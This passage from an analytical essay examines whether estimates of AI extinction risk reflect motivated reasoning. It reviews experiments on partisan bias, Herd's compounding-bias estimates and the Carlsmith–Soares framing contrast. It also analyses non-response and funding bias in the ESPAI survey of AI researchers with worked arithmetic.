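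Ballantyne's warning that debunkers can't trust their own sense of being unbiased relies on this research. The warning still has some support, since people do rate themselves as less biased than others, but the experiments give less reason than he supposed to blame a failure of self-knowledge. Self-knowledge also seems to vary with the topic. In *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, Cusimano and Lombrozo found that people often know they are favouring a belief for moral reasons and think it right to do so. Some AI researchers might therefore admit to a bias if a survey asked them, particularly a bias they were proud of.

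### Unwelcome arguments and unwelcome reading

The political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge published one of the best-known studies of motivated reasoning in 2006. They asked undergraduates to set their feelings aside and judge arguments about gun control and affirmative action objectively. Herd (2026) summarises the results in *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*. Students with strong beliefs and good knowledge of the subject rated arguments for their own side 30% to 40% better. They spent 25% to 50% longer on unwelcome arguments and used most of the extra time to find fault. When asked what they had been thinking, these students listed more than six critical thoughts about each unwelcome argument and about half a critical thought about each welcome one.

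The average effect across many experiments is smaller. *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto, 2018) combined 51 experiments, with more than 18,000 participants, that measured whether people judged the same information more favourably when it suited their politics. The average correlation was 0.245. This means that if one person judges information that suits their politics and another judges the same information when it doesn't suit theirs, the first will give the higher rating about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. The correlation was almost the same for liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255), although each side accuses the other of being the biased one.

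People also tend to choose reading that agrees with them. In a 2009 meta-analysis, William Hart and colleagues combined experiments on this, most of which offered participants a list of titles and recorded which ones they picked. The odds ratio in favour of material that agreed with the participant was 1.92. If people had picked 58% of the agreeable articles and 42% of the disagreeable ones, the odds ratio would be about the same, but they would have picked agreeable articles only 1.4 times as often.

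### Why different priors look like motives

None of these patterns proves motivated reasoning. Taber and Lodge's well-informed students may have criticised unwelcome arguments because they knew good replies to them. Someone who has rejected a dozen arguments for a claim has some reason to expect a flaw in the next one. In *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*, Druckman and McGrath (2019) argued that the evidence on climate change opinions fits equally well with people who are trying to be accurate but disagree about which sources are credible.

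Andrew Little, a political scientist at Berkeley, put the objection in mathematical form in a preprint, *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, and developed the result in a 2025 paper. He assumes that people want their beliefs to be accurate but also want some beliefs to be true. He proves that, in a natural model of this kind, every motivated reasoner has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", an imaginary person with no such motive and a different starting belief, or prior, who ends up with the same belief as the reasoner whatever evidence they both see.

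A simple version of the model multiplies three numbers:

odds a person reports = prior odds × pull of the motive × strength of the evidence

Suppose Dana works for an AI company and Erik has no stake in AI. What Dana has learned so far supports even odds that a new system is dangerous, but her wish for it to be safe divides those odds by four, so she reports 1 to 4, or 20%. Erik has read different things, which support 20%, and he reports that. Then both see a test result that is three times as likely if the system is dangerous. The evidence alone would now take Dana to 3 to 1, but her wish divides that by four, so she reports 3 to 4, or 43%. Erik multiplies 1 to 4 by three and also reports 43%.

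Their reports will match no matter how much evidence they see, because an observer sees only the product of the prior and the motive. Knowing where Dana works doesn't settle the matter, because her employer is only a proxy for her motive, and people who work at AI companies may also have seen different evidence from outsiders. If a critic could find out what Dana would have believed without the wish, that could prove she was motivated, but the surveys don't record it.

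A bias of this kind matters less as evidence accumulates. After six such test results, Dana would report a probability above 99%, and so would a colleague who started from the same evidence but didn't have the wish. Such a bias is much harder to correct in estimates of extinction from AI, because nobody has a series of clear test results to learn from. The effect of a motive on someone's starting estimate could therefore persist for years.

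### Experiments that separate motives from priors

Psychologists knew about the problem before Little's proof. Ditto (2019) told critics in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* that the meta-analysis had deliberately used the studies least open to a Bayesian explanation. More recent experiments are designed to rule that explanation out.

Celniker and Ditto tested for bias by hiding a study's results from some participants. Their 2024 paper, *Of preferences and priors*, reports four experiments with 4,010 participants, and Celniker (2022), *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases*, describes the procedure in detail. In one of the experiments, 501 people read about a study that compared murder rates in ten pairs of neighbouring American states, one with the death penalty and one without. Half of the participants rated the quality of the method before learning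 the result, so they couldn't mark it down for reaching a conclusion they disagreed with. The others first learned that the results supported the death penalty as a deterrent. A companion experiment with 500 people used a real study, which had found that trigger warnings did not reduce anxiety.

In all four experiments, people who knew the result were more influenced by their existing views than people with similar views who did not know it. Knowing the result mostly lowered their ratings of studies with unwelcome results and did little to raise their ratings of studies with welcome ones. A surprising result can be a good reason to suspect a hidden mistake, but Celniker also asked about specific features such as sample size, and a sample is equally adequate whichever way the result comes out.

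Celniker and Ditto measured separately whether participants supported a policy and whether they expected it to work. Each affected the ratings even after controlling for the other. This is fairly good evidence that wishes matter as well as expectations. But a single answer on a seven-point scale measures expectations imperfectly, so some of the apparent effect of supporting a policy may come from expectations the scale missed.

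Random assignment deals with this weakness. In *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026) ran two experiments that gave 1,411 online workers a new allegiance. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, participants took a fake personality test and were told that they belonged to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. They then judged whether statements such as "Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece" were true.

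The teams were random, so on average their members knew the same things about both countries. Participants still accepted statements more readily when they flattered their own team. The effect was small, as Herd notes, but participants had been on their teams for only a few minutes and had almost no stake in them. Some may also have guessed the purpose of the experiment and answered to fit it.

Other researchers use tasks with a right answer. In one design, participants give an estimate that they think is as likely to be too high as too low. They then receive a message, which may be true or false, that the correct answer is higher or lower than their estimate. Because they thought both directions equally likely, the message's direction is no evidence of whether it is true. According to *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025), people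 still trust the message more when it moves them towards a belief they would like to hold. The drawback of such tasks is that there is seldom a correct way to respond to real political information.

Little and Nunnari wanted a test that would work with ordinary information, so they varied the order in which people received it. A rational person should reach the same belief from the same facts in any order. But if learning one fact creates a motive, it can distort how people treat the facts they learn afterward.

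In their first study, 1,500 Democrats and Republicans judged six real state ballot measures. Each participant saw, in random order, which party's politicians supported a measure and a reason for or against it. People were about 12 percentage points more willing to vote for a measure when their own party's politicians supported it than when the other party's did. They also rated reasons about 10 points higher when the reasons agreed with their existing view. Participants seem to have treated their party's support as useful information about the measure, although critics often take such results as signs of bias. Seeing the party information first did not increase its effect. The estimated change was slightly below zero, and the data ruled out an increase of one point or more.

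The second study, of another 1,500 people, produced a different result. Participants were randomly assigned to write arguments for or against ballot measures, with a bonus for persuasive ones. Among those who learned their side only after reading the evidence, people who argued for a measure were 7.1 points more willing to vote for it than people who argued against it. Among those who knew their side before reading, the gap was 4.7 points larger. Both groups read the same kinds of evidence and wrote the same kinds of arguments, so the extra gap probably came from how the second group read the evidence. The researchers also tested whether people better remembered evidence that helped their side, but found no clear difference.

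Little and Nunnari conclude that having to argue for a position contributes more to motivated reasoning than belonging to a party does. They add, more speculatively, that politicians and activists may be more prone to it than ordinary voters. If so, people who debate AI risk in public, on either side, should worry more about their own motivated reasoning than researchers who have never had to defend an estimate.

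### Herd's estimate of compounding bias

Seth Herd studied the brain basis of cognitive biases for a US intelligence research programme and moved to AI alignment in 2022. Herd argues in an essay that experiments like these understate the problem for AI risk because each measures only one step in a person's thinking. Someone forming an opinion on AI chooses how to frame the question, selects evidence, evaluates it and later remembers some of it. They also rely on other people, who have gone through the same steps. If each step passes a slightly biased result to the next, several small biases could produce a large one.

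According to the essay, hope for a bright future could make people too optimistic, while attachment to a theory or pride in facing a grim prospect could make them too pessimistic. The essay doesn't say which side is wrong, but Herd expects almost everyone to be overconfident.

To show how large the total might be, Herd gives each bias a number that multiplies a person's odds, and does this for four kinds of thinker. The table shows two of them, a caricature of an average scientist and a typical participant in an experiment.

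| Step | Average scientist | Typical participant | Where the numbers come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | 1.25 | 1.25 | Guess |
| Selecting evidence | 1.10 | 1.90 | Hart's odds ratio for the participant, a guess for the scientist |
| Evaluating evidence | 1.12 | 1.12 | Herd's conversion of Ditto's average |
| Remembering evidence | 1.10 | 1.10 | Rough reading of mixed results on memory |
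| The same steps through other people | 1.69 | 3.08 | Mostly a guess that they match the person's own biases |
| All steps multiplied | 2.86 | 9.01 | |
| After allowing for biases that pull in different directions | 2.30 | 6.60 | Guess |
| What an unbiased 50% becomes | 69% | 86% | |

In Herd's example, a very careful thinker ends at 58% and a strongly motivated person in an echo chamber ends at 97%. Herd calls these figures little better than order-of-magnitude estimates and invites readers to replace them.

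Much of the total comes from guesses. Without two of them, the framing step and the influence of other people, the typical participant would end at about 66% and the scientist at about 56%. The scientist's remaining six points also depend on a guess about how selectively scientists read.

Even the numbers that come from experiments don't measure what belongs in the table. Hart's meta-analysis covers which articles people pick, not how far their beliefs move after reading them. Suppose each article on a balanced question should multiply the odds by 1.1 in one direction or the other. Someone who reads four articles for a claim and two against will be off by a factor of 1.2, while someone with the same two-to-one preference who reads 20 for and 10 against will be off by a factor of 2.6. Readers who know that their selection was lopsided can also allow for it. Similarly, a 12% higher rating for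 a piece of evidence doesn't mean that the reader's odds rise by 12%.

Little and Nunnari's second study is a rough check on part of the model, because it measured final beliefs and gave participants the evidence instead of letting them choose it. Herd's numbers for evaluating and remembering, with the same allowance for different directions, would put people with opposite motives 7 or 8 percentage points apart. The measured effect of knowing one's side before reading was 4.7 points. So Herd's numbers for these two steps look somewhat high, at least for a task that takes minutes. No experiment has followed people through years of reading and discussion, where Herd thinks most of the compounding happens.

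If the factor of 2.3 for scientists were right, a researcher whose evidence supported a 5% risk of extinction would report about 11% when biased towards alarm and about 2% when biased towards reassurance. That difference would matter for policy, but it is much smaller than the gap between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI safety leaders' 25%. The odds implied by those two estimates differ by a factor of about 87, whereas biases of 2.3 in opposite directions would produce a factor of only about 5. Each group would need a bias of around 9 to explain the whole gap. Apart from the difference in wording, some of the gap probably comes from differences in what the groups know and which arguments they accept.

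### Carlsmith, Soares and the choice of framing

Herd illustrates the framing step with two writers who have both thought carefully about AI risk. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides the path to disaster into six steps, all of which must happen:

- People develop advanced AI.
- They give it dangerous levels of power.
- It has goals its makers did not intend.
- Nobody corrects this in time.
- The AI seeks power.
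- The result is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gave each step a probability, multiplied them and got about 5%, which he later raised to around 10%.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks what would have to go right if very capable AI arrives soon. World conditions must allow people to use the AI well, someone must solve the technical alignment problem, and the organisations in control must actually use the AI well. He thinks each is unlikely and puts the chance of disaster above 90%.

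A person with moderate opinions could reach either answer. If they give each of Carlsmith's steps a 60% chance, assuming the earlier steps have happened, the risk is about 5%. If they give each of Soares's three conditions a 45% chance, the chance that all three hold is about 9%, so the risk is about 91%. Neither the 60% nor the 45% looks extreme, but they lead to contradictory estimates of the risk. Soares assumes that someone will build the AI, but removing that step from Carlsmith's list raises the 5% only to about 8%.

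Carlsmith's method starts by assuming that things will go well unless several things go wrong, and Soares's by assuming that they will go badly unless several things go right. Herd reports being able to make the two agree, but only with deliberate effort. This doesn't show that framing caused either writer's conclusion. Each may have chosen the structure that best expressed what he already believed, and Herd doubts that experienced thinkers are tied to one framing. Herd also looked for experiments measuring this kind of framing effect and found none close enough to use.

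The example does show that two people could disagree by a factor of nearly 20 without either wanting a particular answer. A critic who saw only the 5% and the 91% might easily look for a motive.

### From volunteers to experts

Experts differ from the participants in these experiments in ways that could make them more or less biased. They know more, which helps them find mistakes in their own reasoning but also objections to arguments they dislike. In Taber and Lodge's study, the best-informed students showed the largest effects. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand's *Bayesian or biased?* compared people's final political beliefs with what an unbiased reasoner would have believed. In that study, however, people who scored higher on a test of analytic thinking came closer to the unbiased answer, and there was little sign that such thinking made political bias worse. Herd interprets the wider literature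 as showing that expertise usually makes little difference either way.

Professional training doesn't remove the tendency to see bias mainly in other people. Mandel and colleagues cite surveys in which forensic experts saw bias as a problem among their colleagues but much less so in their own work.

Feedback may matter more than knowledge. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists who had long disagreed about expert intuition, concluded in 2009 that people can develop reliable intuitions where events follow stable patterns and they get plenty of practice with quick, clear feedback. Chess players and firefighters work under these conditions, but long-range political forecasters don't. AI researchers get quick feedback on whether their code works, but none on whether AI will cause human extinction. Herd makes the same point about superforecasters, who built their records on questions that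 were resolved much sooner.

Experts also spend longer on a question than participants in a 25-minute online study, and have more at stake. A researcher may have defended the same position for years in front of colleagues whose respect matters. Little and Nunnari's results suggest that such a person would read new evidence less fairly than someone who only had to form a view, but a 4.7-point effect from a single writing task doesn't show how large the effect would be over a career.

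Researchers could test this by adapting Celniker and Ditto's method. They could describe a new safety test to people who build AI systems and to people who work on AI risk, and ask both groups to rate the test's method. Half of each group would rate it before learning whether the system had behaved dangerously, and half afterward. If AI developers rated the test lower only when they knew the result was alarming, or safety researchers only when they knew it was reassuring, critics could cite a measured bias instead of a plausible motive.

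## Who answers surveys of AI researchers

A survey can mislead because of who replies, even if the answers are free of motivated reasoning. Critics have made this charge against the ESPAI. About 85% of the researchers with working email addresses did not respond to its 2023 round. If most of these researchers were less worried than those who responded, the survey's median estimate of a 5% chance of outcomes such as human extinction overstates the concern in the field.

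### How the ESPAI works

Katja Grace's team invites researchers who have recently published papers, without judging who counts as an expert. In 2016 and 2022 it invited people who had published at two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal, JMLR. The team collected about 21,800 names from work published at these venues in 2022 and found email addresses for 20,066. Of those addresses, 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people responded, or 15% of the working addresses.

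The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, but it included the organisers' names and affiliations and links to earlier rounds. The team announced the survey in advance and sent at least four reminders. It tested payment on two pilot groups of about 1,000 researchers each, offering $50 to one and nothing to the other. The group offered $50 responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team offered everyone $50 for the survey, which took a median of 16 minutes.

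No respondent sees all the questions. The survey software gives most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents, which lets the team cover more topics without making the survey longer. When only 655 people answer a question, it is usually because only about a quarter of respondents received it. Because the software chooses these groups at random, each is a fair sample of everyone who responded.

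Everyone who completes the survey gets two questions about catastrophe. The first tells them to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, which run from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The second asks for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and comes in three versions. Grace and colleagues report these results for 2023:

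| Question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Extinction or severe disempowerment caused by AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same, caused by AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The medians have hardly changed since the survey began. The median answer to the first question was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The team asked two versions of the second question in both 2022 and 2023, and each had the same median in both years.

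The questions cover more than extinction, though headlines often report these results as a risk of extinction. Grace admits that nobody knows how respondents divide their probability between everyone dying and other disasters of similar severity. Some mentioned outcomes other than extinction in their written comments.

Grace's team ran a fourth round in 2024. AI Impacts described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025, but does not appear to have published them as of early December 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, lists the three earlier rounds among the major expert surveys but has no entry for 2024. The latest published ESPAI results are therefore three years old and predate most of the recent progress in AI.

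### Why worried researchers might answer more often

*Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) presented the 2023 results on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Many of its members regard AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Within four hours, a commenter called lilly objected that researchers who weren't concerned about AI risk might not have opened the survey, and would have answered it differently. Lilly credited the team with trying to reduce this bias but remained sceptical of a survey with a 15% response rate. Some leading medical journals ask for at least 60%.

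Grace and colleagues consider a 15% response rate normal for a large survey of experts. They cite an analysis of 199 surveys, which found a median rate of 26% and would predict about 10% for a survey with more than 20,000 invitations. The University College London survey of AI researchers had a rate of 4%. But a normal response rate doesn't protect a survey from bias, since the other surveys may be biased too. The dispute is about how strongly researchers' opinions were linked to whether they replied.

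Scientific American spoke to three invited researchers, and only one, Dietterich, gave the survey's questions as part of his reason for declining. Some questions required him to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built, and he thought almost any answer to those could be used to support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, also thought the survey encouraged baseless speculation, but he had already taken it and regretted doing so. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, never looked at the questions closely enough to object, because she generally ignores emails from strangers who ask her to do more work.

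Only Dietterich's refusal fits the charge. Van Erven disapproved of the survey but is in the sample, and Mitchell stayed out for a reason unrelated to her view of the risk. Three cases are too few to show which kind is most common.

Mitchell also suspected that people with full inboxes would drop out, leaving junior researchers and people keen to be heard. She pointed out that the team had not invited authors from FAccT and AIES, the leading conferences on AI and ethics. A higher response rate wouldn't fix that omission. Adding four venues in 2023 made little difference to the results, but those venues publish technical work, and authors at ethics conferences might differ more.

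Selection could also work in the opposite direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Someone excited about AI has as much reason to fill in a survey on "the future of AI progress" as someone afraid of it.

### Dropouts and skipped questions

Grace replied to these criticisms in AI Impacts' FAQ of October 2025. Contrary to one version of the criticism, few unconcerned researchers started the 2023 survey and then left in disgust at the questions about extinction. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it, and 90% answered even the most-skipped one.

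Grace also works out the worst case, in which the 5% who left early were the least concerned people in the sample and the least concerned 5% of those remaining skipped the second question on extinction. The true medians would then be at about the 47th and 45th percentiles of the answers the team received. The answer at both percentiles is still 5%.

This rules out item non-response as an explanation for the 2023 median. It would not rule it out for the 2022 survey, because only 73% of respondents finished. If everyone who dropped out that year had been the least concerned, the median for all respondents would have been at about the 32nd percentile of the answers received, which could easily be below 5%.

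A further 492 people, about 15% of everyone who opened the 2023 survey, left without answering anything. Grace thinks they could have added only a little bias, because they saw at most the first three pages, and only the third mentions extinction. But in the extreme case where all 492 left because they thought the subject was absurd, and would have given extremely bad outcomes less than a 5% chance, the share of people giving at least 5% would fall from 58% to 49%, and the median would fall just below 5%. Many of them probably left for more ordinary reasons, but the median is still more sensitive to these missing answers than the high completion rate suggests.

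Grace also takes the low dropout rate as evidence that few people refused the survey because they expected questions about existential risk, on the grounds that otherwise more people would have quit when they reached those questions. This is weaker evidence, because a researcher who is ten minutes into a 16-minute survey and expects $50 at the end has a good reason to finish it, even if they would never have started it knowing what it contained. Van Erven's experience shows that people can disapprove of the survey and still complete it.

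### Whether recipients could guess the subject

Questions about extinction can deter people from taking a survey only if they know or suspect that it includes such questions. Grace argues that most recipients did not know or suspect this, because the invitation was vague and extinction was not prominent in the earlier results it linked to.

Some recipients could have recognised the organisers instead. In 2022 Grace sent invitations with different combinations of names and logos, including those of Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI. Every combination of logos had a response rate of 8% or 9% before reminders. Grace says this was not a careful experiment, because other parts of the invitation varied too. The 2016 round is perhaps better evidence. AI Impacts was almost unknown then, yet the response rate was somewhat higher than in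 2023 and the median for extremely bad outcomes was the same.

Grace and colleagues acknowledge, however, that by 2023 recipients were increasingly likely to know of the survey, because earlier rounds had received a lot of publicity and many researchers had already taken part. The vague wording therefore protects later rounds less than the earliest one.

### Respondents who had thought little about the subject

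Grace's best reply concerns respondents who had no strong interest in AI risk. The survey asked how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The lowest two of the five options were "very little" (for example, "I can't remember thinking about this") and "a little" (for people who had heard the subject come up in conversation a few times). Among respondents who chose either, the median probability they gave for extinction or severe disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample.

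People who have hardly thought about a danger are unlikely to take a survey to warn others about it, so the result makes it very hard to believe that AI safety campaigners produced the 5% median by responding in large numbers.

Only 10.3% of respondents said they had given the subject "a great deal" of thought, an option the survey illustrated with the example of having a particular interest in it. This group should include nearly all the AI safety researchers in the sample. Even if everyone in it gave at least 5% to extremely bad outcomes, removing them all would leave (57.8 − 10.3) ÷ (100 − 10.3), or 53%, of the remaining respondents giving at least 5%, so the median would still be at least 5%.

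Removing over-represented respondents doesn't correct for people who didn't take part, though. Dietterich had evidently thought about the subject, so he would not have been in the low-interest group even if he had replied. If many well-informed sceptics refused as he did, the median for the whole field would be lower than the survey reports, but the median for the low-interest group would be unaffected. The check also can't rule out a milder effect within that group, where people with a vague sense of unease may have been slightly more willing to take part than people with none.

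The figures for people who had thought more about the subject are less clear. Grace and colleagues report that 71% of those who had given it "a lot" or "a great deal" of thought put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%, but also that this group's median answer to the same question was 5%. These can't both be right, because the first figure would put the median above 10%. The 71% is probably the mistake. Only 38% of the whole sample gave 10% or more, and if the 71% were right, almost nobody who had thought a "moderate amount" could have done so. On the separate questions about extinction, the median was 9% for people who had thought more and 5% for those who had thought less. Extra responses from interested people would therefore raise the average somewhat, but they can't explain the median.

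Other answers make it unlikely that the sample is full of campaigners. Of the respondents, 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks came "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstanding AI research. Asked which rate of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 39% chose faster than the current speed and 35% chose slower. And 68% thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones.

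### Sex, region, seniority and employer

In a discussion of *2022 AI expert survey results*, a member of the survey team said that the team had no data on selection bias and that it was hard to think of a good way to measure it. Another participant suggested collecting demographic details on people who had not responded. The team did this in 2023, using public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents.

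| Group | Response in 2023 | Opinions of those who responded |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in industry | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Median of 5% on extinction, the same as in academia |
| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Fewer extreme predictions, good or bad |
| Authors with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to respond as the average | 59% gave extremely bad outcomes at least 5%, against 58% overall |
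| Researchers in Asia | 84% as likely to respond as the average | Median of 10% on extinction for those with undergraduate degrees from Asia, against 5% for Europe and North America |

Researchers in industry were the most under-represented group in the table, but their median was the same as that of academics, so more replies from them would probably change little. Women gave different answers, but they were only about 10% of the people contacted. At 66% of the average response rate, they would make up 6.6% of the sample. Even if the share of women giving at least 5% were 20 percentage points lower than the share of men, this under-representation would raise the overall share by only 0.7 points.

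The response bias for Asia lowers the survey's estimates of the risk, whereas critics suspect that bias raises them. About 39% of the respondents who gave their undergraduate region had studied in Asia. If people who studied there responded at 84% of the average rate, they would make up about 46% of a fully representative sample, and its estimates of the risk would be slightly higher.

The results give limited support to Mitchell's suspicion about seniority. Senior authors were less likely to respond, but answers varied little with citation count and more with time in the field. Among people who had worked in their current field for at least 20 years, 48% put the probability of extremely bad outcomes at 5% or higher, so the group's median was just under 5%.

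A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* thought the survey was well done but wanted the team to correct for such differences by weighting, which means counting answers from under-represented groups more heavily. The commenter expected this to have only small effects, and the figures above suggest the same. But weighting works only for characteristics that the team can look up. Two academics of the same age, sex, country and citation count can hold opposite opinions about AI risk, and if only the worried one replies, no demographic comparison will reveal it.

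### How far selective response could move the results

Nobody has measured the link between opinion and replying, so the most anyone can do is calculate what links of different strengths would imply. Suppose researchers who give at least 5% respond *r* times as often as researchers who give less. If the first group makes up half of the replies, its true share of the population is 1/(1 + *r*).

For example, suppose the team writes to 18,000 researchers, of whom 6,000 would give at least 5% and 12,000 would give less. The first group responds at a rate of 22.5% and the second at 11.25%, so *r* is 2. Each group sends in 1,350 replies. The overall response rate is 15%, and half of the respondents give at least 5%, although only a third of the researchers contacted would.

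If the observed share is *s* instead of a half, the formula becomes:

true share = *s* ÷ (*s* + *r*(1 − *s*))

In 2023, 58% of respondents put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 5% or more, and 38% put it at 10% or more. The table shows what the true shares would be for several values of *r*. In the last column, *r* compares people who put the chance at 10% or more with everyone else.

| *r* | If 50% of replies are above the line | At least 5% (58% of replies) | At least 10% (38% of replies) |
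|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 (worried people respond less) | 60% | 67% | 48% |
| 1 (no link) | 50% | 58% | 38% |
| 1.5 | 40% | 48% | 29% |
| 2 | 33% | 41% | 23% |
| 3 | 25% | 31% | 17% |

The median of 5% holds as long as at least half of researchers would give 5% or more. Since 58% of replies were at or above that level, the true median would be below 5% only if *r* exceeded about 1.37. That would mean a little over a quarter of the unconcerned researchers who would otherwise have replied had stayed away because of their opinion.

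When a median does move, it can move much further than a share. People tend to give round numbers, so answers cluster at 1%, 5% and 10%, with gaps between them. The median stays at 5% as long as the middle respondent is in that cluster, but jumps to the next lower answer once the middle respondent falls below it.

Suppose 100 replies are split as in the second row of the next table. The detailed split is invented, but it matches the published shares of 58% and 38%. The third row corrects for *r* = 1.5 by counting each answer below 5% as 1.5 answers.

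| Answer | 0% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 20 | 10 | 12 | 20 | 38 |
| Corrected | 30 | 15 | 18 | 20 | 38 |

The share giving at least 5% falls by about a sixth, from 58% to 48%, while the median falls by more than half, from 5% to 2%. With these numbers, the median would stay at 2% even if *r* were 3. A headline figure of 5% can therefore look very stable from one survey to the next and still depend on a fairly small difference in who replies. The finding that a large share of researchers see a serious chance of disaster is more secure, because even at *r* = 3, 31% give at least 5%.

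### What value of *r* is plausible

There is very little direct evidence on whether people refuse the survey because of their opinions. In 2024 the team gave people who did not want to take the survey a link for explaining why, and only 12 of the tens of thousands of recipients used it. Two of them cited consequences they expected from such research, including that it would draw attention to long-term risks at the expense of systemic problems.

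Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that reasons of this kind might account for about 10% of non-respondents, and thinks that even this is probably too high. If 10% were right, the bias would be modest. Ten percent of the 2023 non-respondents is nearly 1,570 people, or 8.5% of everyone the team reached. If all of them would have given less than 5%, and everyone else decided whether to reply for reasons unrelated to their estimates, the true share giving at least 5% would be about 53%, equivalent to an *r* of about 1.2, and the median would remain at 5%. But 12 volunteers and an informal poll can't establish that 10% is an upper limit, and researchers who said "I don't have time" might have found the time if they had thought the subject was urgent, so their answer may partly reflect their opinion.

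Working in industry lowered the response rate by a factor of at least 1.6, presumably because of busy schedules, company rules and a smaller need for $50. If being unconcerned about AI risk had as strong an effect, at most 46% of researchers would put the risk at 5% or more. Opinions on AI risk are unlikely to have mattered that much, because the invitation didn't mention the subject, though they might have for people who already knew the survey. A factor of 2 would require half of the unconcerned researchers who would otherwise have responded to stay away, or worried researchers to be twice as likely to respond. Grace's checks don't rule this out, but no evidence suggests an effect that large.

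Probably between 45% and 65% of these researchers would have given extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance in 2023. This range is a judgment based on the arithmetic and the indirect checks, not a statistical confidence interval.

### Following up the people who did not reply

The team could settle most of this dispute by following up with 400 non-respondents chosen at random. It could contact them personally, offer a larger payment and ask only one or two questions. If 300 answered, the share of them giving at least 5% would be accurate to within about six percentage points, apart from any bias from missing the 100 who still refused.

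If replying were unrelated to opinion, about 58% of the non-respondents would give at least 5%. The figure would be about 46% if *r* were 1.5, and about 38% if it were 2. A sample of 300 is large enough to distinguish 58% from the two lower figures. The people who still refused would leave some doubt, but much less than the 85% who did not reply in 2023.

Grace accepts that the team could do more, and suggests paying some respondents much more than $50 to estimate the effect. Money alone may not be enough, since Grace has also said that offering $100 in an earlier round did not raise the response rate. Personal contact and a one-minute questionnaire might work better for people short of time.

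The team could test for this bias with data it already has. People who replied only after the fourth reminder nearly became non-respondents, so if their median estimate of risk is lower than that of people who replied at once, the survey may overrepresent worried researchers. The team could also compare its pilot groups, because it chose at random who would be offered payment. Payment attracts people who want the money, whatever they think about AI. If worried researchers were the ones who replied without payment, the first answers from the unpaid group should have shown more concern than those from the paid group.

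### The charge that funders shaped the survey

Scientific American also reported that some researchers suspected AI Impacts' funding had influenced the way the survey asked about extinction. AI Impacts had received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, which support work on existential risk from AI. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies effective altruism's campaigns on AI, said that some people in the field were uncomfortable with the focus on existential risk. Grace and colleagues name Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as funders of the 2023 survey.

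This is a bias argument, so by Ballantyne's standard a critic needs reason to believe that such funding distorts surveys, that it distorted this one, and that nothing counteracted the distortion. The critics have shown that a motive could exist, but none of the objections in the article includes evidence that a funder asked for a result or that the team changed a question to please a funder.

Grace replies that the team has little incentive to please funders, because money for this kind of work has been easy to find. AI Impacts also paid respondents about $100,000, much of what it had raised for the survey, to reduce non-response bias. Grace thinks it would be strange to spend so much on removing a bias and then feel obliged to put it back. Grace also told Scientific American that people at AI Impacts held more varied beliefs than outsiders assumed, and pointed to Grace's own essay setting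 out the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction.

The point about incentives is less reassuring than it sounds, because funders who worry about AI risk would not need to pressure anyone if they chose researchers who already shared their concern. Those researchers would find money easily because they and the funders agree. Funding could still affect which surveys exist and which subjects they cover, even if everyone who works on them is honest, as with the lawyer's expert witness in Ballantyne's example.

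The payments to respondents are better evidence, because paying people who don't care about the subject is a poor way to get an alarming result. The team also registered its analysis plan before the survey, and AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers. Anyone who suspects bias can read the questions and recalculate the medians, so the funders' views matter little for these parts of the survey. Readers can also judge Dietterich's objection to the questions without knowing who funded the survey.

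Openness can't show what a different team would have asked or who would have replied. The nearest thing to a test is a 2019 survey by a team led by Baobao Zhang, which Grace and colleagues describe. It went to 2,652 authors from the two conferences that the ESPAI used in 2016 and 2022, and 524 (20%) took part. The median probability they gave to extremely bad outcomes from high-level machine intelligence was 2%.

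The 2019 result gives critics some support, since it is lower than the 5% that the ESPAI found before and after it. It isn't a clean test of the funding charge, because Zhang and Allan Dafoe, another member of the 2019 team, had also worked on the 2016 ESPAI. The two teams could also have surveyed researchers with almost the same opinions, since a moderate change in who replied moved the median from 5% to 2% in the invented example above.

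## How wording, answer scales and online panels change the reported risk

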